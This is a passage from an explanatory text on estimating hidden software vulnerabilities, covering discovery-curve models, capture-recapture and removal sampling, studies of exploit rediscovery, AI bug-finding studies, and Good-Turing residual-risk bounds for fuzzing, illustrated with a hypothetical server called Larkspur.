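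In January 2005, Windows 95 had 50 known vulnerabilities in 15 million lines of code, or 0.0033 per thousand lines. Windows 98 had 66 in 18 million, or 0.0037 per thousand. Windows XP, then a little over three years old, had 0.0022 per thousand, and Alhazmi and colleagues expected that density to rise, perhaps to about the level of the other two. At that level, XP's 40 million lines would have contained 130 to 150 vulnerabilities, again far fewer than people went on to find.

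Density also varied a great deal within the Windows family. Windows NT 4.0, a server system, already had 0.0112 known vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code, about three times as many as Windows 95. Alhazmi and colleagues suggest that this is because more of a server's code handles access from outside, and because people had probably tested it more thoroughly. If the second reason is right, known density partly depends on how hard people have looked, a problem that also affects the discovery curves.

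Llansó and McNeil use program size to estimate what share of a system's vulnerabilities are latent, meaning unknown to its makers. They multiply the number of lines of code by an assumed flaw rate, then assume that 1% of flaws are exploitable vulnerabilities. They subtract the known vulnerabilities from this total, using 86 in every case. That is the median number of NVD entries per year for a large operating system between 2007 and 2016.

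They worked through five cases. The last three are generic systems from organisations at different levels of the Capability Maturity Model, a five-level scale of how disciplined a developer's processes are.

| Case | Lines of code | Flaws per thousand lines | Estimated total vulnerabilities | Latent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows NT | 16 million | 0.63 | 100 | 15% |
| Windows 2000 | 35 million | 1.8 | 630 | 86.3% |
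| Generic system, level 5 | 50 million | 1.0 | 500 | 82.8% |
| Generic system, level 4 | 50 million | 2.2 | 1,100 | 92.2% |
| Generic system, level 3 | 50 million | 4.9 | 2,450 | 96.5% |

Llansó and McNeil conclude that a risk assessment that lists only known vulnerabilities will miss most of the possible attacks. That is good advice, but their percentages support it only weakly. The known number is always 86, so any estimated total above 172 means that most vulnerabilities are latent, and the totals depend on assumed rates. One of those rates, the 1%, could be far off, since they also cite Shin and Williams, who observed 15% in Firefox.

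The 86 is doubtful too, because it covers one year's finds, while the total covers every vulnerability in the code. Llansó and McNeil justify the comparison by assuming that vendors patch each flaw immediately and that new flaws arrive about as fast as old ones disappear. The Windows NT case can't be right as it stands, at least if it refers to version 4.0, because Alhazmi and colleagues had already counted 179 known vulnerabilities in that version, more than the supposed total of 100. Llansó and McNeil say their equation still needs independent validation, and that this is difficult because no procedure finds every vulnerability in a large system.

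### Independent tests on browsers

Nobody can directly check an estimate of a product's total vulnerabilities, but a curve's forecast for the next few months can be checked once those months have passed. For years, most tests of discovery models came from the people who had proposed them. *An Independent Validation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (Nguyen and Massacci, 2012) fitted six models to 17 releases of Firefox, Chrome and Internet Explorer, and a statistical test rejected 55 of the 102 resulting curves. *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (Nguyen and Massacci, 2013) added Safari and tested eight models on 30 releases.

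They had three complaints about earlier evaluations. One was that researchers seldom said what they were counting. A memory problem in Firefox 13 had one entry in Mozilla's advisories, three in its bug tracker and three in the NVD, so it could count as one vulnerability or three. The 2012 study found that the choice of what to count affects how well the models fit.

Researchers had also often treated all versions of a product as one program, although a new Firefox version could differ from the previous one in 30% or more of its code. Combining the versions' discovery records can produce a trend that no single version has.

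The most serious complaint was that researchers usually fitted a curve once, to all the data they had, and reported how closely it matched. Matching past data is much easier than predicting, because a running total never falls and many rising curves with two or three adjustable constants will pass close to it. The usual chi-squared test, which adds up the squared gaps between curve and record, each divided by the expected count, also accepts poor fits too easily. It assumes that each count covers different flaws, but the totals for neighbouring months consist almost entirely of the same ones.

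Nguyen and Massacci therefore measured fit and prediction separately. For fit, they refitted each curve every month as new data came in. For prediction, they fitted each curve to the record up to a given month, kept the constants fixed, and compared the extended curve with the vulnerabilities found over the next 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. A curve scored one point when the test accepted it and half a point when the result was inconclusive. They considered an average below 0.5 inadequate.

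A straight line did best for browsers between six and twelve months old. Discoveries in young browsers came at a roughly steady rate, and a line has no levelling-off point to estimate. The logistic curve did best for browsers between one and three years old. After three years no model fitted well, and no model could adequately predict 24 months ahead at any age. The journal version, *An empirical methodology to evaluate vulnerability discovery models* (2014), also recommends a straight line for the first 6 to 12 months.

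Even where the straight line did best, its score could be only borderline, as when it forecast a full year ahead for a young browser. The ranking is also little help in estimating totals. A straight line has no total, and the logistic curve was ranked on forecasts of up to a year, which could be right even when its total, *B*, was badly wrong. In the mail program's first year, for example, totals of 200 and 2,000 predicted the same finds.

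Old releases were also hard to model. Reports of flaws in Firefox 1.0 rose steadily for about 20 months, almost stopped for the next 20, and then began to rise again. Newer versions still contained much of its code, so flaws found there counted against the old version too. None of the six models in Nguyen and Massacci's 2012 study could fit this record.

Part of the late rise may not be real. In a University of Trento dissertation, *Empirical Methods for Evaluating Vulnerability Models*, Nguyen (2014) checked the code of old browser versions for evidence of the flaws reported in them. The results suggest that the public record systematically overstates how many flaws those versions had.

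### Can a curve beat an average?

The browser studies compared the models with one another. *Qubes OS Security in the Public Record* (De Gregorio, 2026) also compared them with a much simpler baseline, the average of the previous three years. Qubes OS is a desktop operating system that runs groups of applications in separate virtual machines, so an intruder in one can't easily reach the rest. Its developers published 109 security bulletins between 2011 and August 2025.

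The Yamada model, an S-shaped curve, fit the yearly counts best. It implied an eventual total of about 241 bulletins, with a 95% interval from about 160 to 729. That would leave between 51 and 620 still to come, assuming the curve has the right shape. De Gregorio considers the interval too wide to support a precise claim that the supply is running out.

To test the forecasts, De Gregorio fitted each model to at least the first five years of data and forecast the following year. He then added that year's real count and repeated the process, making ten forecasts in all. The three-year average missed by 2.67 bulletins a year and the Yamada curve by 2.68. The logistic curve missed by 4.88, worse than repeating the previous year's number, which missed by 3.20. None of these errors is small compared with the nine or ten bulletins in a typical year since 2018.

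De Gregorio then applied the Diebold-Mariano test, a standard check on whether one method's forecast errors are smaller than another's by more than chance would explain. The *p*-value for the average against the Yamada curve was 0.978, so there was no sign of a difference. Ten forecasts are too few to prove that the two are equally good, but they give a planner no reason to prefer a curve to an average that takes a minute to work out. On a second series, which counted vulnerabilities instead of bulletins, the average again did best, though the difference was not statistically significant.

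The bulletins also show how much a product's record can depend on other products. De Gregorio traced 87 of the 109 to outside components, mainly processors and Xen, the software that runs the virtual machines. Of the 109 bulletins, 23 concern processor flaws related to Spectre, in which a chip leaks secrets while it runs instructions ahead of time. All 23 date from 2018 or later, so a curve fitted to the bulletins of 2011 to 2017 would have contained no information about them.

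### Forecasting the flaws that have exploits

Some defenders care more about flaws with a working exploit than about flaws in general. These are scarce, which makes it hard to fit a curve to their discovery record. By 2017 Chrome had 1,837 reported vulnerabilities, but only 78 had a public exploit. Movahedi, Cukier and Gashi (2020), in *Predicting the Discovery Pattern of Publically Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, tested whether the record of all reported vulnerabilities could help predict the discovery of exploited ones. They counted a flaw as exploited if the Exploit Database, a public archive, contained an exploit for it, whether or not attackers had used it.

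They studied four operating systems and four browsers, using data up to 2014 to forecast 2015 to 2017. For one set of forecasts, they fitted eight discovery curves to all reported flaws and scaled the results down to estimate exploited flaws. In Windows, for example, the typical wait for the next exploited flaw was about 3.5 times the wait for the next flaw of any kind, so they divided the curve by 3.5, while for Chrome they divided by 50. For another set, they fitted the same curves directly to the exploited flaws. They also trained a neural network to estimate the number of exploited flaws from recent counts of all flaws.

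The network gave the best forecasts for seven of the eight products. Its average error ranged from 1.7% for IOS, the system on Cisco's network equipment, to 17.8% for Chrome. For Firefox, a curve fitted to the exploited flaws alone did better, with an error of 1% against 2.6%. The larger record was little help to the curves, since using all flaws gave the best curve result only for Mac and Internet Explorer. There were too few exploited flaws to train a network on those alone, so the study can't show how much of the network's success came from the extra data.

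The low percentages are also easier to achieve than they look, because they measure errors in the running total, which includes every exploited flaw from before 2015. A forecast could be poor for the new flaws and still be close overall. The network predicts one 30-day period at a time from recent counts, while the curves keep a shape fixed at the end of 2014, which may have given the network an advantage. Movahedi and colleagues didn't include a simple average in the comparison. They also pooled all versions of each product to get enough data, despite Nguyen and Massacci's objection. The network has no constant for the eventual total, so Larkspur's vendor couldn't learn how many flaws are left from even an excellent forecast.

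### When the conditions behind the record change

A curve with a finite total describes a program that stays the same while people remove its flaws. Most programs change constantly. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, replaces the fixed total with a pool that can refill:

change in hidden flaws = flaws introduced − flaws discovered − flaws removed unnoticed

The last term covers cases such as deleting an old feature, which also removes any undiscovered flaws in it. As in the earlier example of Larkspur's 400 flaws, a better search tool causes a burst of finds that dies down even though new flaws keep arriving. A forecaster who fitted an S-shaped curve to the burst could easily conclude, wrongly, that no flaws were left to find when it ended.

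Changes in search effort are just as hard to handle. Alhazmi and Malaiya had earlier built a model that replaced calendar time with the amount of use, based on how many computers ran the software and for how long. It fitted very well, but the data were hard to collect. Use is also an imperfect measure of search effort, because people find ordinary bugs by accident while they work, but most vulnerabilities are found only by someone looking for them.

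Repair capacity can distort the record too. In Faghani's model, a team can fix only so many flaws in a given period, and the rest wait in a queue. If a vendor publishes each flaw only once it has a fix, the published count will rise no faster than the team can fix flaws. The curve will straighten even while the queue of unpublished flaws grows.

A change in how vulnerabilities are counted can create a jump in the record even when nothing else has changed. Since February 2024, the Linux kernel has had its own CVE Numbering Authority, which gives an identifier to every fix with a plausible security consequence. It also assigned identifiers to earlier fixes. A curve fitted to the kernel's CVE counts would span this change in policy. In *Security Fix Dynamics*, Beale (2026) therefore also used the kernel's source history, in which developers usually label a fix with the earlier change that it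 repairs.

That history was steady through 2025, so extrapolating from it would not have predicted the rise in 2026. Beale measured how often fixes needed further repair. For fixes between one and three years old, the rate stayed between 8.8 and 10.9 repairs per 1,000 fixes a year from 2019 to 2025. It rose to 17 in the first four months of 2026, as AI tools came into wide use, and to 31 between May and September.

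The change went well beyond faulty fixes. Across all kernel code more than six months old, developers made fixes at 1.5 times the normal rate for code of that age in the first quarter of 2026, 2.5 times in the second and 3.9 times in the third. The share of fixed vulnerabilities that were more than ten years old also rose, from about 16% to 25%. These flaws had been in the code throughout the stable years, but earlier searches had missed them. Firefox's discovery record departed from its earlier trend in much the same way in spring 2026.

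Beale found no sign of a trend in the kernel's record that would allow even a rough estimate of its total number of vulnerabilities. Even the near future is uncertain, because an exponential curve, a straight line and a logistic curve all fit the 2026 rise about equally well but project fix rates of about 25, 8 and 5 times normal, respectively, by the end of 2027. Beale expects another six to nine months of data to show more clearly which trend the kernel is following.

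## What does overlap between independent searches reveal?

Larkspur's vendor can also estimate the number of hidden flaws without a discovery record. It could hire two teams to search the same version of the server separately, then count the flaws that both teams find. If the two lists are nearly identical, searchers like these probably have little left to find, but if they barely overlap, each team has seen only a small part of what is there. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations.

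### From frogs to flaws

Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, explains the method with frogs in a pond. A biologist catches *a* frogs, marks them and lets them go. A week later she catches *b* frogs and sees that *m* of them carry marks. If the marked frogs have mixed evenly with the rest, marks should be as common in the second catch as in the whole pond, which holds *N* frogs:

*m* / *b* = *a* / *N*, so *N* = *a* × *b* / *m*

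This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. With 41 frogs in the first catch, 62 in the second and six marked, it gives 424 frogs.

The formula tends to overshoot when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer when there is no overlap, because it then divides by zero. Geer recommends a corrected version, usually credited to the statistician Douglas Chapman:

*N* = (*a* + 1) × (*b* + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

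For the same frogs, this gives 377.

Suppose Larkspur's two teams find 20 and 15 flaws, with 6 in common. The first formula gives a total of 20 × 15 / 6 = 50 flaws, and Chapman's gives 21 × 16 / 7 − 1 = 47. Together the teams have found 29 different flaws, so about 20 remain. The estimate is rough because the counts are small. With five flaws in common, the first formula would have given 60, and with seven, 43. The usual standard error for Chapman's estimate is about 10 here, so the total could plausibly be from 29 to nearly 70.

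Even that range is valid only if the method's assumptions hold. The biologist assumes that catching a frog doesn't change its behaviour, that marked frogs mix fully with the others, that every frog is equally easy to catch, and that the population stays the same between catches. For Larkspur, the teams mustn't exchange notes, every flaw must be equally easy to find, and nobody may change the code between searches. Someone also has to decide reliably whether two reports describe the same flaw.

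A vendor can meet some of these conditions with its own staff. Leverett and colleagues describe a version in which a code review team finds flaws and leaves them unfixed, to see whether the quality assurance team finds the same ones. They warn that the estimate may be of little use if programmers are changing the code quickly.

### When both teams find the easy flaws

The least realistic of these assumptions is that all flaws are equally hard to find. Suppose both teams use the same popular tools and find the easy flaws first, so that they share 12 flaws instead of 6. The first estimate falls from 50 to 25. The teams have now found 23 different flaws, fewer than before, but because only two seem to remain, the vendor has more reason to think the search is nearly complete.

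An example with a known total shows how large the error can be. Suppose Larkspur has 100 flaws, 20 easy to find and 80 hard. Each team has a 60% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 5% chance of finding each hard one. On average, a team finds 12 easy flaws and 4 hard ones. The two teams will share about seven easy flaws and rarely any hard ones, so the formula gives a total of about 35. The estimate leaves out most of the hard flaws because they rarely appear on either list.

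Geer found a partial remedy in a 1993 paper by Vander Wiel and Votta, who studied design reviews at Bell Labs by simulating reviewers of varying skill looking for faults of varying difficulty. They recommended sorting the faults into groups of similar difficulty and making a separate estimate for each group. In the example, this would give the right answer on average for the easy flaws. But the teams would find the same hard flaw in only about one trial in five, and without a shared flaw there is no usable estimate for the hard flaws, which are the most likely to remain.

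Overlap can also be too small. If one team specialises in Larkspur's web portal and the other in its document converter, they might both find only one of the same flaws, and the formula would then give 300.

Geer suggested hiring three or more firms to attack the same product independently, or to analyse its code. In 2015 he knew of nobody who had used capture-recapture to count zero-days. With three lists, the vendor can count the flaws found by one, two or all three teams. If some flaws are much easier to find than others, unusually many will appear on all three lists and unusually many on only one. This pattern can be a sign that the simple estimate is too low, but it doesn't show how many flaws are too hard for all three teams to find. Similar reasoning can also work within a single automated testing run.

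### Removing flaws and planting them

A vendor that fixes flaws as it goes can use removal sampling. Suppose testers find and fix 30 flaws in one month, then 24 in the next with the same effort. The catch has fallen by a fifth, which suggests that a month's work removes a fifth of the flaws present. The first 30 were therefore a fifth of the original total, which was 150. In general, if the two rounds find *a* and *b* flaws:

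*N* = *a*² / (*a* − *b*)

Geer's example is a pond where the first hunt removes 78 frogs and the second removes 57, for an estimate of about 290.

Like the Goel-Okumoto curve, the method assumes that each round finds the same share of the remaining flaws and that repairs introduce no new ones. The estimate is also very sensitive to the number of flaws found in each round. If Larkspur's testers had found 27 flaws in the second month, the estimate would have doubled to 300, and if they had found 30, the method would have given no estimate. A better tool or an extra tester could easily raise the count that much.

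Geer suggested treating a product's patches as a removal experiment. If patches keep coming at a constant rate, the product may have too many flaws for repairs to make a noticeable difference. He added that one patch may fix several flaws. Increasing search effort can also hide a decline in the number of remaining flaws, as it could have in Rescorla's data.

Another option, which Leverett and colleagues also mention, is to plant flaws deliberately and see how many the testers find. The planted flaws play the same role as the marked frogs. If the vendor hides 20 flaws in a test copy of Larkspur and the testers find 15 of them, their success rate is 75%. If they also find 30 real flaws, the estimated total number of real flaws is 30 / 0.75 = 40.

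This works only if the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones and the testers can't tell them apart. An engineer who has to invent 20 flaws in an afternoon will probably write obvious ones, such as a missing length check. If the testers find 75% of those but only 25% of the real flaws, the true total is 120.

### How often do outsiders find a secret flaw?

Capture-recapture also happens by accident, whenever two people independently find the same flaw. Governments are particularly interested in how often this happens because an intelligence agency that keeps a flaw secret to use it leaves everyone else exposed if somebody else finds it.

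Overlap is usually hard to measure because people who keep flaws secret don't publish lists of them. Ablon and Bogart had rare access to such a list for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), their report for the research organisation RAND. The list came from a private group of exploit developers, whom they call BUSBY, and covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. They checked which of the underlying flaws other people had since made public.

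Outsiders had disclosed about 40% of them over the 14 years. But a group with a stockpile would regularly discard the exploits that had become public, so Ablon and Bogart also calculated the share lost in shorter periods. The median was 5.76% for a year and 0.87% for 90 days. They estimated that an exploit's flaw remains publicly unknown for 6.9 years on average after the group finds it, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.39 to 8.84 years.

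The average lifetime and the yearly disclosure rate are hard to reconcile. If flaws became public at a steady rate and lasted 6.9 years on average, about 13% would become public in the first year, more than twice the yearly figure of 5.76%. The report also estimates that a quarter become public within about 18 months. Much of the difference probably comes from what each calculation includes. The lifetimes cover 127 exploits with a known discovery date and a clear fate. The yearly figure is a median over many calendar years, for a stockpile that also included exploits of uncertain status and exploits disabled by code changes. The 13% figure is probably the better estimate of the chance that a newly found flaw will become public within a year.

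Even the higher figure doesn't show how many flaws exist. Ablon and Bogart point out that low overlap could mean that flaws are either plentiful or very hard to find. It could also mean that private exploit developers and public bug hunters look for different things. Automated testing and reading code, for instance, often reveal different flaws. Conversely, people who use the same technique may keep finding the same hard-to-find flaw.

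Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* noted that the data set was small and possibly unusual. It also noted that the study measured how often secret flaws become public, which isn't quite critics' main worry about government secrecy. If a foreign agency had found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept it secret too, the study would have counted it as undiscovered, so the true rate of rediscovery is probably higher than the rate of disclosure.

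### Duplicate reports and a correction

Bug trackers provide a different kind of evidence, because they record when a second person reports a flaw the vendor already knows about. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected more than 2,600 vulnerabilities from the records of Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two independent parties found it, whether or not it became public, and the overall rediscovery rate was 12.7%.

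| Study | What counted as overlap | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | Outsiders disclosed a flaw from a private stockpile | 5.76% in a year, about 40% over 14 years |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome, 2009–2017 | Two parties reported the flaw | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues, Firefox | Two parties reported the flaw | 14% |
| Herr and colleagues, Android, 2016–2017 | Two parties reported the flaw | 21.9% |

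Herr and colleagues also cite Ozment, who found in his 2005 reply to Rescorla that Microsoft had credited more than one discoverer for just under 8% of the flaws in its bulletins from 2002 to 2004.

The figures in the table come from a revised version of *Taking Stock*. According to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*, the original July 2017 version put rediscovery within a year at 15% to 20%. Herr and colleagues also suggested in that version that flaws kept secret by the US government might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year.

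Critics found problems, and before the end of the month Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, admitted two mistakes. They had trusted the labels in Chrome's bug database, where many "duplicates" were automatic reports from Google's own testing system, ClusterFuzz, or repeat reports from one person. They had also overstated their claim about government flaws, which they called a thought experiment at best. The claim rested on an outside estimate of the size of the National Security Agency's stockpile, and they had no evidence that the agency's flaws resembled the ones in their data.

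Their first recount put Chrome's rate at 6% to 9%, and the full revision in October raised it to 10.8%. They dropped the thought experiment. In the revision, they count a flaw as rediscovered only if two different parties found it, but one of those parties can still be ClusterFuzz, so the rate doesn't measure how often two people find the same flaw. They defend including ClusterFuzz on the grounds that Google built it to find flaws before attackers do.

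For Android and Chrome, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. This may be partly because the vendor then fixed the flaw, leaving nothing to rediscover in the current version. If so, the rates understate how often people would find a flaw that stayed unfixed. BUSBY's flaws stayed unfixed until somebody disclosed them, so the 40% is a better guide to *p*, Rescorla's term for the chance of eventual rediscovery. It is still below the two thirds that his formula required in the earlier example, though it would rise as more of the flaws became public.

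### AI models and maintainers find different bugs

Overlap is easier to measure now that AI models can search the same code many times cheaply. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) took copies of 20 open-source projects as they stood on 1 January 2025. They then used AI models to pick out the repairs among the 13,254 changes that maintainers made over the next 18 months, and to check which bugs were already present in the copies. That left about 2,457 bugs, though a manual check of 100 of them rejected 12.

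These are bugs of every kind, and most have nothing to do with security. Only 15 involved missing or weak permission checks. The projects are in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, which prevent memory errors such as the one in Larkspur's filename code. The study therefore can't show how many vulnerabilities a program has, but it shows how well the counting methods work.

Paina and colleagues first estimated how many of the original bugs maintainers would eventually fix. Like removal sampling, the method depends on how quickly fixes of the old bugs become rarer. Maintainers work in bursts, so the researchers measured time by the number of bug-fixing changes instead of days. They fitted three curves to 2,445 of the bugs and tested whether each curve could forecast the second half of the record from the first.

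| Curve | Fixed within 5 years | Fixed within 10 years | Eventually fixed | Forecast for second half (actual: 1,049) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 5,195 | 7,197 | 13,030 | 928 |
| Weibull | 5,326 | 7,471 | 15,089 | 957 |
| Lognormal | 5,884 | 9,389 | 747,859 | 1,008 |

The curves give roughly similar forecasts for the next five years, but the one that forecasts best puts the eventual total at 747,859 bugs, about 50 times as many as the others. The projects contain about 1.1 million lines of code, so that total would mean about two bugs for every three lines. Paina and colleagues conclude that the record sets no finite upper limit on the number of bugs.

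Ten AI models then searched the January 2025 code. The best run found 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers later fixed. No more than 8.1% of any model's reports matched one of those bugs, but most of the unmatched reports still seem to be correct. A panel of AI judges, which had to try to demonstrate each bug, confirmed 84% of a sample of them. One of the researchers graded 180 reports without seeing the panel's verdicts and agreed with the panel on 93% of those where both reached a verdict.

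The models and the maintainers find different bugs. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the models' reports but only 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. Maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle a kind of input it was supposed to support. They may notice such bugs because users run into them, whereas the models mostly read the code.

Capture-recapture estimates depend heavily on which two searches are compared. An average run of GPT-5.6 Luna reported about 2,640 distinct bugs, and another run found 57% of them again. If the two runs are treated as independent searches, the Lincoln-Petersen formula gives a total of about 4,600 bugs. If the second search is instead the maintainers' work, the overlap is much smaller and the formula gives about 36,000. Two runs of the same model tend to find the same bugs, which lowers the first estimate, while the model and the maintainers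 tend to find different ones, which raises the second.

Using models from different companies only partly solves the problem. Another model had a 5% chance of finding a bug on the maintainers' list when none of nine Luna runs had found it, and an 87% chance when all nine had. A vendor that hires two firms to search with different models may still get two very similar lists.

### A stable core and an endless tail

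The estimate of 4,600 from two Luna runs was too low as a count of what Luna would report. Paina and colleagues had 5,689 distinct findings after five runs and 7,472 after ten. They also ran Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 five times and got 15,233.

They counted how many findings had appeared in exactly one run, exactly two runs, and so on, then tested three explanations of the pattern. The simplest assumed a finite pool in which every finding was equally likely to turn up in any run. It fitted extremely badly. For Luna, it implied a pool of 7,577 findings, so ten runs should have found all but 105, but the runs were still producing many new findings. The second explanation also assumed a finite pool but allowed some findings to be more likely to turn up than others. It fitted much better, but the data still clearly ruled it out.

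Only the third, a stable-beta process, passed the statistical test for both AI models, and for Luna the result was fairly close (*p* = 0.064). This process assumes a core of findings that most runs report and an endless supply of rarer ones. The number of distinct findings therefore never stops growing, but it grows ever more slowly. With the values fitted to Luna, each doubling of the number of runs would eventually increase the number of distinct findings by about 22%.

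A fixed piece of code contains a finite number of bugs, so an endless supply of findings can't all be real. Paina and colleagues therefore infer that false reports build up as the runs continue. If the code has *U* real bugs and the combined list has *K* entries, at least 1 − *U*/*K* of the entries are false whenever *K* is larger than *U*. For example, if the 20 projects contained 10,000 real bugs and the list had reached 40,000 entries, at least three quarters of the entries would be false. The false share approaches 100% as the list grows without limit.

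Nobody knows *U*, so nobody can say when this would become a serious problem. The argument also extends a pattern from five or ten runs to an unlimited number, and the supply might run out well after the tenth. Each run can stay mostly correct because it reports the same core findings again. The AI judges accepted 89% of the reports they could decide on from Luna's first run. A long combined list can become less accurate, because it counts each correct finding only once while later runs keep adding new mistakes.

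Larkspur's vendor could therefore badly overestimate the number of flaws by running a model a hundred times and counting everything it reports. The vendor could keep only the findings that appear in several runs, and in *PROBE* these matched the maintainers' fixes more often. But real flaws that are hard to find also tend to appear in only one run, so this filter would remove some of the flaws the vendor most needs to know about.

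### Can other models find what Mythos found?

A flaw that one searcher has already found can serve the same purpose as a planted flaw, with the advantage of being real. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) used six flaws that Anthropic had credited to Claude Mythos Preview or that public evidence strongly linked to it. The flaws were in the operating systems OpenBSD, FreeBSD and Linux, and in FFmpeg, a program that many browsers and media players use to decode video.

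The test, published in May 2026, gave three other AI models a large advantage by providing the file that contained each flaw, or both files in FreeBSD's case, so they didn't have to search the whole system. Each model had three attempts at each flaw, without internet access or any hint about the answer. David and Gervais then checked by hand whether the model had described the right flaw.

| Model | Successes in 18 attempts | What it found |
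|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | FreeBSD flaw three times, one FFmpeg flaw twice |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | FreeBSD flaw once |
| Kimi K2 | 0 | None |

GPT-5.5 also found another of the FFmpeg flaws while searching the same file for a different one. The second row may describe an older model than its label suggests, because David and Gervais list the technical identifier of Claude Opus 4, from May 2025.

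The FreeBSD flaw was the most visible of the six. The code copies data into a 128-byte buffer without checking the data's length, which an attacker controls. None of the models found the flaw in OpenBSD, where the code mishandles a message about which parts of a transmission have arrived. That error does damage only later, in another part of the same routine. Such differences in how hard flaws are to find make capture-recapture estimates too low.

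The low success rates don't show that the models can't find the other flaws. Each search of a file was limited to one finding and 15 minutes, whereas Anthropic had described a much larger effort with many parallel searches. If a file contains ten flaws, a model that reports one real flaw at random will usually miss the one it is scored on. Anthropic had also presumably chosen to publicise some of its more impressive finds.

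The models submitted 53 findings in all, most of them plausible problems other than the known flaw. If many of these are real, the files contain far more flaws than Mythos's public record suggests, and the low overlap suggests that many remain. If most are false, the low overlap is weak evidence about what is left. David and Gervais didn't try to exploit the alternatives to find out which were real. They recommend adding files without the known flaws to future tests, to measure how often the models report problems that don't exist.

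## How much risk remains when testing stops finding flaws?

Suppose Larkspur's vendor has tested the server automatically for a week and nothing has gone wrong. The vendor can't learn much from comparing two teams' lists of flaws if both are empty. But a long automated run repeats itself many times, and the pattern of repeats contains information about what the run hasn't yet found.

### Testing with generated inputs

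A fuzzer is a tool that generates inputs, runs a program on each one and checks for errors. For Larkspur, an input might be a normal upload with a few bytes changed. Many memory errors don't crash a program straight away, so testers often add a tool such as AddressSanitizer, which reports them when they happen. Google's OSS-Fuzz service fuzzes open-source software continuously. In its first five years it found about 41,000 bugs in over 650 projects, according to *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023).

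A fuzzer can show that a program has errors but not that it has none, because the fuzzer may not have reached the faulty part. Some researchers have therefore argued that a run without errors justifies no particular degree of confidence, however long it lasts. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) challenges this view with a method from ecology.

An ecologist surveying rainforest insects can't catch every species, so she uses the rare species in her sample to estimate what she missed. Böhme applies this method to fuzzing. He treats each input as an insect and what the program does with it, such as the path it takes through the code, as the insect's species. He hypothesizes that the rare behaviours a fuzzer has already triggered are the best guide to undiscovered ones.

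### Behaviours seen exactly once

Suppose the fuzzer has tried a million inputs on Larkspur, and ten behaviours have turned up exactly once. Pick one of the million inputs at random and pretend it came last. It would have shown something new only if no other input produced the same behaviour, and that is true of ten inputs in the million. If the fuzzer generates every input in the same way, whatever happened before, the real next input is no different from the one picked. Its chance of showing something new is therefore about 10 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 100,000. In general, with *f*₁ behaviours seen once in *n* inputs:

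discovery probability ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

The algebra gives the same answer. If behaviour *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the expected number of behaviours seen exactly once is the sum of *n* *p*ᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*n*−1) over all behaviours. Dividing by *n* leaves the sum of *p*ᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*n*−1), which is the expected chance that the last input showed a behaviour the others had not. The estimate therefore describes the risk after *n* − 1 inputs rather than *n*, a difference that hardly matters after a million inputs.

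This is the Good-Turing estimate, which The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces to Alan Turing's work on the German Enigma cipher machine. Even at a chance of 1 in 100,000, a fuzzer that tries a thousand inputs a second would at first see something new about every 100 seconds.

Estimating how many behaviours remain unseen is harder. The statistician Anne Chao proposed a minimum in 1984, based on *f*₁ and on *f*₂, the number of behaviours seen exactly twice:

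unseen behaviours ≥ *f*₁² / (2 × *f*₂)

If five behaviours have turned up twice on Larkspur, the minimum is 100 / 10 = 10. The formula comes from the case where all the rare behaviours are equally likely and each turns up λ times on average. The numbers seen zero times, once and twice should then be in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. Ten seen once and five seen twice fit λ = 1, which means about ten unseen. If some rare behaviours are much rarer than others, more will have stayed hidden, which is why the formula gives a minimum.

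There is no matching maximum for the number of unseen behaviours. The chance of 1 in 100,000 could come from ten behaviours that each have a chance of one in a million, or from ten million that each have a chance of one in a trillion.

### What the estimate can and can't bound

The first error that a fuzzer exposes is always a new behaviour. Böhme calls the chance that the next input exposes an error the residual risk. As long as no error has appeared, this risk can't be higher than the discovery probability, which is the chance that the next input shows any new behaviour. If Larkspur's discovery probability is 1 in 100,000, its residual risk is at most 1 in 100,000 per input. This limit holds even for an error in code that the fuzzer has already run many times, provided the testers' tools can detect the error and count it as a separate behaviour.

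The bound applies to the true discovery probability, and *f*₁ / *n* is only an estimate of it. A run may by chance contain no behaviours seen exactly once, which makes the estimate zero. That is too low if the program has anything left to discover. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) replaces the zero count with one in such cases.

We can't infer the number of vulnerabilities from residual risk, for the same reason that Chao's formula gives no maximum. Larkspur's residual risk would be the same whether it contained one flaw triggered by one input in a million or a thousand flaws each triggered by one input in a billion. The fuzzer also can't expose flaws in code that its setup never runs, or a missing permission check if its tools detect only memory errors.

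An attacker's chance of finding a flaw is different again, because he doesn't have to generate inputs as the vendor's fuzzer does. He can read the code, compare it with a recent patch, or run a better fuzzer for longer. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits its claim to an attacker with similar or smaller resources than the tester's and a fuzzer that is no more efficient, but few vendors can be sure that all their attackers fit that description.

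### One input can show many new things

The discussion so far has assumed that each input has one behaviour. Fuzzers usually record which pieces of code an input runs (its coverage), and a single input may run thousands. Dividing the number of pieces that exactly one input has run by the number of inputs then gives the expected *number* of new pieces per input, which can be far higher than the chance that an input runs any new piece.

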